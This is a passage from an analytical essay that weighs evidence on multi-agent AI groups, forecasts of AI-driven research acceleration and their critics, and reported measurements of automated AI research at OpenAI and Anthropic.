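Many studies of agent groups instead compare giving a fixed budget to one agent with dividing it among several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations of model, task and organization. Each single agent had the same total number of steps as a whole group, so it could take more steps than any one member of the group.

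The results depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, groups with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than single agents, because members could research company filings, news and other sources at the same time. But groups whose members never communicated still scored 57 percent higher than single agents, so most of the gain came from dividing the work. In web research, groups without communication did 35 percent worse than single agents, while groups whose members debated did 9 percent better.

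Every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent at making objects in the video game Minecraft. These tasks take a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent could make an object in three moves, but a coordinator might ask one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the object. The messages used up steps that the group needed for the task.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. If this were a general rule, communication would matter less as agents became more capable, but the evidence for a fixed threshold is weak. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical relationship behind it fails a stricter test, and that Kim and colleagues offer it only as a practical guide.

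Yang and Shi tried the rule on customer-service tasks, with a limit on how much the agents could write. Groups of three did worse than single agents in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Without the limit, the groups at best matched single agents while writing 5.5 times as much. However, the planning agent could not see descriptions of the tools another agent was using, so a better-designed group might have done better.

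These negative results are consistent with those of Park and colleagues, whose five-agent teams also failed when they had to divide one agent's moves. For a population of AI researchers, though, the question is usually what happens when every member has enough resources to do useful work alone, rather than when members split one researcher's resources.

### From small teams to large groups

Most of these tests involved two to 16 agents, but Anthropic had 45 agents share a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents specialized, built their own tools and reviewed each other's findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while isolated agents found 21.

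But the communicating agents used about four times as many tokens, and they could search anywhere, while the isolated agents had to search assigned locations. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those locations. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The experiment therefore shows that a large group can choose its own targets productively, but not that communication made the search itself more efficient.

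Building a single large program is harder to divide among agents than finding flaws, where one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a fantasy game. As groups grew, a smaller share of their changes made it into the common program, and this share fell steeply for the older models. Most newer models avoided conflicts by hardly touching each other's code. Only agents running the newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, both worked on shared code and combined most of their changes. All the games were bad, and the experiment had no isolated agents for comparison.

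Coordination overhead also appears in smaller groups. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens, on average, in groups of about eight and more in larger groups. Token use does not measure the quality of the websites, and the best group size will differ between tasks. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that the advantage Park and colleagues found in moving from three agents to five continues up to thousands. They say that returns may diminish beyond five.

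### What scored tasks can show about science

Small, scored tasks are useful because researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. When a team of five regularly solves a game that no isolated copy has solved in 64 attempts, communication almost certainly helped.

The tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult. Someone else has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as progress, and teams that are good at improving a score might be no better at making those choices. Agents can also check their work quickly, as in the Equational Theories Project, but this is rarely possible in research. A higher packing score also may not provide any useful insight into other problems.

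A result is more convincing as a discovery if it also works outside the task that produced it. Gao and colleagues' agents used data on a single protein to improve a method for predicting how mutations affect proteins. When they applied the improved method to 217 datasets without further changes, the average correlation between its predictions and the measurements rose from 0.657 to 0.700. On the original protein, the group did modestly better than a single agent given the same number of experiments, averaging 0.838 over three runs compared with the single agent's 0.809 over three runs.

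Groups of agents have also contributed to open research problems. Park and colleagues mention that the key idea for an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, came from an exchange between two of Anthropic's agents. They also mention that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents at once for its Navier–Stokes result. These examples are far closer to science than a puzzle game is, but each is a single success without a comparison group. To find out how much communication contributed, someone would have to give 10,000 isolated agents the same problem and computing power.

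## How fast a large population of AI researchers could advance knowledge

Nobody has tested what millions of AI researchers could discover together. To predict it, we have to estimate how much research effort AI systems will supply, how much progress that effort will produce, and how much the need for experiments and equipment will slow that progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate all three and use them to forecast a century of progress in less than a decade. Some steps in their argument are much weaker than others.

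### From computing power to research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measured AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to contribute as much. They estimated its growth from the trends of early 2025. Developers were increasing the computing power used to train their largest models about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were also cutting the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. Together, these trends were equivalent to increasing training computing power more than tenfold a year. The computing power available for running trained models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

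MacAskill and Moorhouse next estimate how much better training would increase the number of AI researchers. They assume that a tenfold gain in training lets developers run a model of the same ability at a tenth of the cost. If developers spend the savings on more copies and have 2.5 times as much hardware, the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold a year. The true figure could be higher, because developers also find better ways to use models they have already trained, and a smarter model may be worth more than extra copies of an old one.

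The assumption about cost is the weakest part of this calculation. It rests mainly on the price of running a model with a given score on a general knowledge test, which fell 500-fold in less than three years. But a small new model that matches an older one on a test may not match it at research. A footnote in the paper also gives a less favorable rule for language models, in which running costs only halve when training improves fourfold. The number of AI researchers would then grow about eightfold a year.

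The human research workforce grows by about 4 percent a year, so it takes almost 18 years to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. At that rate it would double 4.6 times a year, about 80 times as often as the human workforce. They say it grows 600 times faster because they compare 2,400 percent annual growth with 4 percent, which exaggerates the gap.

Such growth matters little while AI systems can't do most research. The forecast therefore starts when AI systems together contribute as much research thinking as all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner. They consider two scenarios for the decade after that. In the conservative one, power shortages prevent larger training runs and other improvements slow down, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold over the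 decade. In the aggressive one, AI systems speed up their own improvement and effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillionfold. (The paper's recap gives ten-billionfold for the conservative scenario, but the components in its table multiply to ten million.)

### The effort needed for a century of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the ideas production function with a duplication exponent λ of 0.75 and a difficulty exponent β of 2.4. For knowledge to grow ten times as fast from the first day, research effort has to jump about 22-fold, because duplication wastes part of the increase. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate, to keep up with the growing difficulty. After ten years it is about 620 times its original level. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping, they estimate that it must double about once a year, reaching roughly 1,000 times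 its original level over the decade.

Solving the same equation exactly shows that effort would have to grow faster, by about 2.2-fold a year, or 2,700-fold over the decade. This is much more than the 210-fold jump calculated earlier for the same λ, because gradually growing effort is concentrated near the end of the decade. The difference hardly matters if effort grows ten-millionfold. In the conservative scenario, the equation gives about 280 years of progress in ten years, close to the just over 300 that MacAskill and Moorhouse report.

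It matters far more whether thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this shortage by raising their requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold; the exact solution is about 80,000-fold. But they assume an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1, so enough thinking can always compensate. The table shows how much progress their conservative scenario would produce for other values of σ, if thinking is 70 percent of research spending and everything else stays at today's level.

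| Assumption | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 280 years |
| σ = 1 | 170 years |
| σ = 0.83 | 70 years |
| σ = 0.5 | 18 years |

The lower rows are too pessimistic in one respect, because companies and governments would build more laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very strong incentives to do so, with robots later running many of the experiments. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine or particle physics. However, a new theorem can't replace a cancer drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, which would reduce its effect on economy-wide productivity.

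Returns to research effort could also diminish more steeply. Under an assumption that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Phil Trammell, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times as much effort would then make knowledge grow only 13 times as fast. Since effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, the average speed-up over the decade would be about sevenfold, even if ideas did not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that under this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

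### Trends since the forecast

Computing power has grown faster at the leading companies than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year. Some of this growth may reflect OpenAI's growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI also used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, so not all of the increase went to running models.

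AI systems have also learned to do longer tasks sooner than expected. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a trend in which the length of the tasks that models can usually complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months. If that continues, in 2027 models could do tasks that take a person weeks. The older trend implied that models would complete many month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031. But these trends come mainly from software tasks with a clear measure of success, and a month of open-ended research may be much harder than a month of programming.

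### How many AI workers the hardware can support

The usual way to count AI workers is to divide the number of tokens AI systems produce by the number one worker's job would take. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 80 million workers.

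However, GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person would. On software tasks that take people an hour, it used between 100,000 and a million. A full day's work would take eight times that, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods and estimates 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Other researchers compare the hardware with the human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 calculations a second, OpenAI's hardware could match only about 100,000 brains. This is about one-seventieth of 7 million, although Epoch AI describes the gap as 500-fold.

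*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. This estimate is close to Epoch AI's only by coincidence, because it covers the whole world rather than one company. It also assumes each worker uses about 2.9 million tokens a day, 12 times Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses a simpler conversion, counting half an hour on an H100 chip as an hour of expert labor on tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If all these chips ran models day and night, they would do as much work as about 50 million full-time experts, or five times the world's ten million researchers.

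Developers may already have enough hardware to run a very large population of AI workers, although they need many of the chips for training and experiments. But they lack systems that can do a researcher's whole job. Even with hardware for 50 million workers, they would not have 50 million researchers if people still had to choose the problems and judge the results.

*Counting AGIs* estimates the number of AI systems that developers could run if those systems could do the whole job. For 2030, it gives 22 million if each system needs as much computation as a human brain, and 6.1 billion if the cost of producing a token stays the same as it was for GPT-4. If the first such systems need a thousand times as many tokens as a person for the same work, both estimates fall by a factor of a thousand. The lower one becomes 22,000, similar to the essay's estimate that thousands or tens of thousands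 of people drive AI progress today.

### When discoveries add researchers

In these calculations, research effort grows mostly because companies buy more chips, but the research itself could also increase it. If AI researchers find a way to run AI systems with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who may then find the next improvement sooner.

Suppose that research effort depends on knowledge in this way:

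S = c · A^φ

Here c is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly new knowledge increases research effort. If φ is 1, doubling knowledge doubles effort. Putting this into the ideas production function gives:

g = θ · c^λ · A^(λφ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λφ is greater than β, which means each advance must add enough research effort, after duplication, to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next advance. If λφ equals β, growth stays steady, and if λφ is smaller, growth slows.

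For example, let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that φ is 1. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, the next three doublings take about 10, 8.5 and 7 months. According to the equation, efficiency would become infinite after a little over six years, so in practice some other limit would have to stop the process first. If β is 1.25, the next three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months, so progress slows even though each generation of AI researchers is larger than the last.

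Most inventions fall far short of this condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers time, including those at Xerox working on better photocopiers, but the feedback died out almost immediately. For technology in the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, φ would have to exceed 3.2, which means each doubling of technology would have to increase research effort more than ninefold.

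Progress in AI software is more likely to accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance. They think AI systems working on AI software are about as likely as not to cause accelerating progress. Acceleration is less likely if researchers can't substitute for computing power in experiments, because better software alone doesn't add chips.

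### Chollet and Yudkowsky on steady progress

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the history of science is evidence against this kind of acceleration. Science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet in Chollet's view, physics progressed about as much in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second, although the number of researchers was doubling every 15 to 20 years. He explained that scientists make the easier discoveries first, communication gets harder as fields grow, and newcomers need more training.

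Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, published *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* the same year. He argues that history shows only what happens when society adds researchers with no better brains, so we can't use it to judge what better minds could do. Humans achieved things that no number of chimpanzees could. Yudkowsky has also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go in a few days and surpassed what human players had learned over many centuries.

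AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine doesn't always have to repeat slow human progress. However, Go has fixed rules and every game has a clear winner, so the example is more relevant to mathematics than to biology.

Chollet's observation also fits the ideas production function, but the same equation predicts rapid acceleration if research effort starts growing fivefold a year instead of 4 percent a year. History suggests that λφ has been below β while new researchers have had to be born and educated. We can't infer from that history whether λφ would stay below β if a discovery could add researchers the next day.

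### Growth through the whole economy

Other critics doubt that a single mind could outgrow the society around it. According to Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, the writer Magnus Vinding treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and argues that most of this ability comes from language, tools and other people. He thinks a tribe of thirty humans without inherited knowledge would be hardly more powerful than thirty chimpanzees. Much of the knowledge that keeps an economy running is also unwritten, such as which knobs to turn on an oil rig, and people can learn it only by trial and error. An advanced AI system would therefore need to cooperate with human society for a long time.

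Robin Hanson and J. Storrs Hall had made similar arguments. Hall noted that while one AI system improves itself, the rest of the economy is improving too, so the system does better to specialize and trade.

But Hall thought that a community of AI systems could still grow very quickly. In his scenario, it grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, or about 3.3-fold a year. That is somewhat slower than in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. AI systems might also come to deal mainly with each other, since if they thought a thousand times as fast as people, an hour's wait for a human colleague would feel like six weeks.

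Sotala agrees that a community of AI systems might outgrow humanity, but doubts that unwritten knowledge would delay it for long. He regards such knowledge as a kind of pattern recognition, which AI systems learn well from large amounts of data. He expects businesses to install sensors and reorganize their work to supply that data. A commenter thought Sotala had not dealt with the more basic delay of waiting for factories and transport, which might stretch the AI systems' growth over decades.

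Vinding's argument is a stronger objection to a lone superintelligence than to a large population that shares its results, since he gives cooperation most of the credit for human achievement. It counts against a large population only if thinking is one of many limits on progress. There is some evidence that it is, since world economic growth slowed from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, even as computers took over more and more calculation. However, those computers automated only some tasks, which in Jones and Tonetti's model would bring only moderate gains.

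### Automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies now use their own systems to develop better ones, which provides the first measurements of how much AI speeds up research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

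OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work measures how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will slow it down.

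*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how much of the whole research process its Claude models can handle. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude then rated each category on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude was rating its own contribution, so the ratings are not independent, and the tasks it leads may not be the ones that matter most for progress.

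Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another test, Claude agents working in parallel shared their findings while they studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, their method did not work as well on full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

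Human decisions are also becoming a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by a combined index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

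Employees reported much larger gains. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate for an earlier model was about four times as much output. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's 1.9, which averages over a year in which the models kept improving. Employees may also overestimate their gains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if employees were 12 times as productive, the whole company would not be 12 times as fast unless experiments also sped up.

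Outsiders can't easily check METR's result, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said revealing the causes of the speed-up might help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

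If all of science became 1.9 times as fast and stayed at that pace, a century of progress would take about 53 years. But METR measured the abilities of AI models, not growth in verified knowledge. The same agents would probably speed up biology less than AI research, because more of biology's experiments are physical.

Developers could also choose to go more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast assumes that they do not agree to do this. In September 2026, Amodei called for all leading AI companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Restrictions on a single model may have little effect on total research. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in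 a week, but researchers used more on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.
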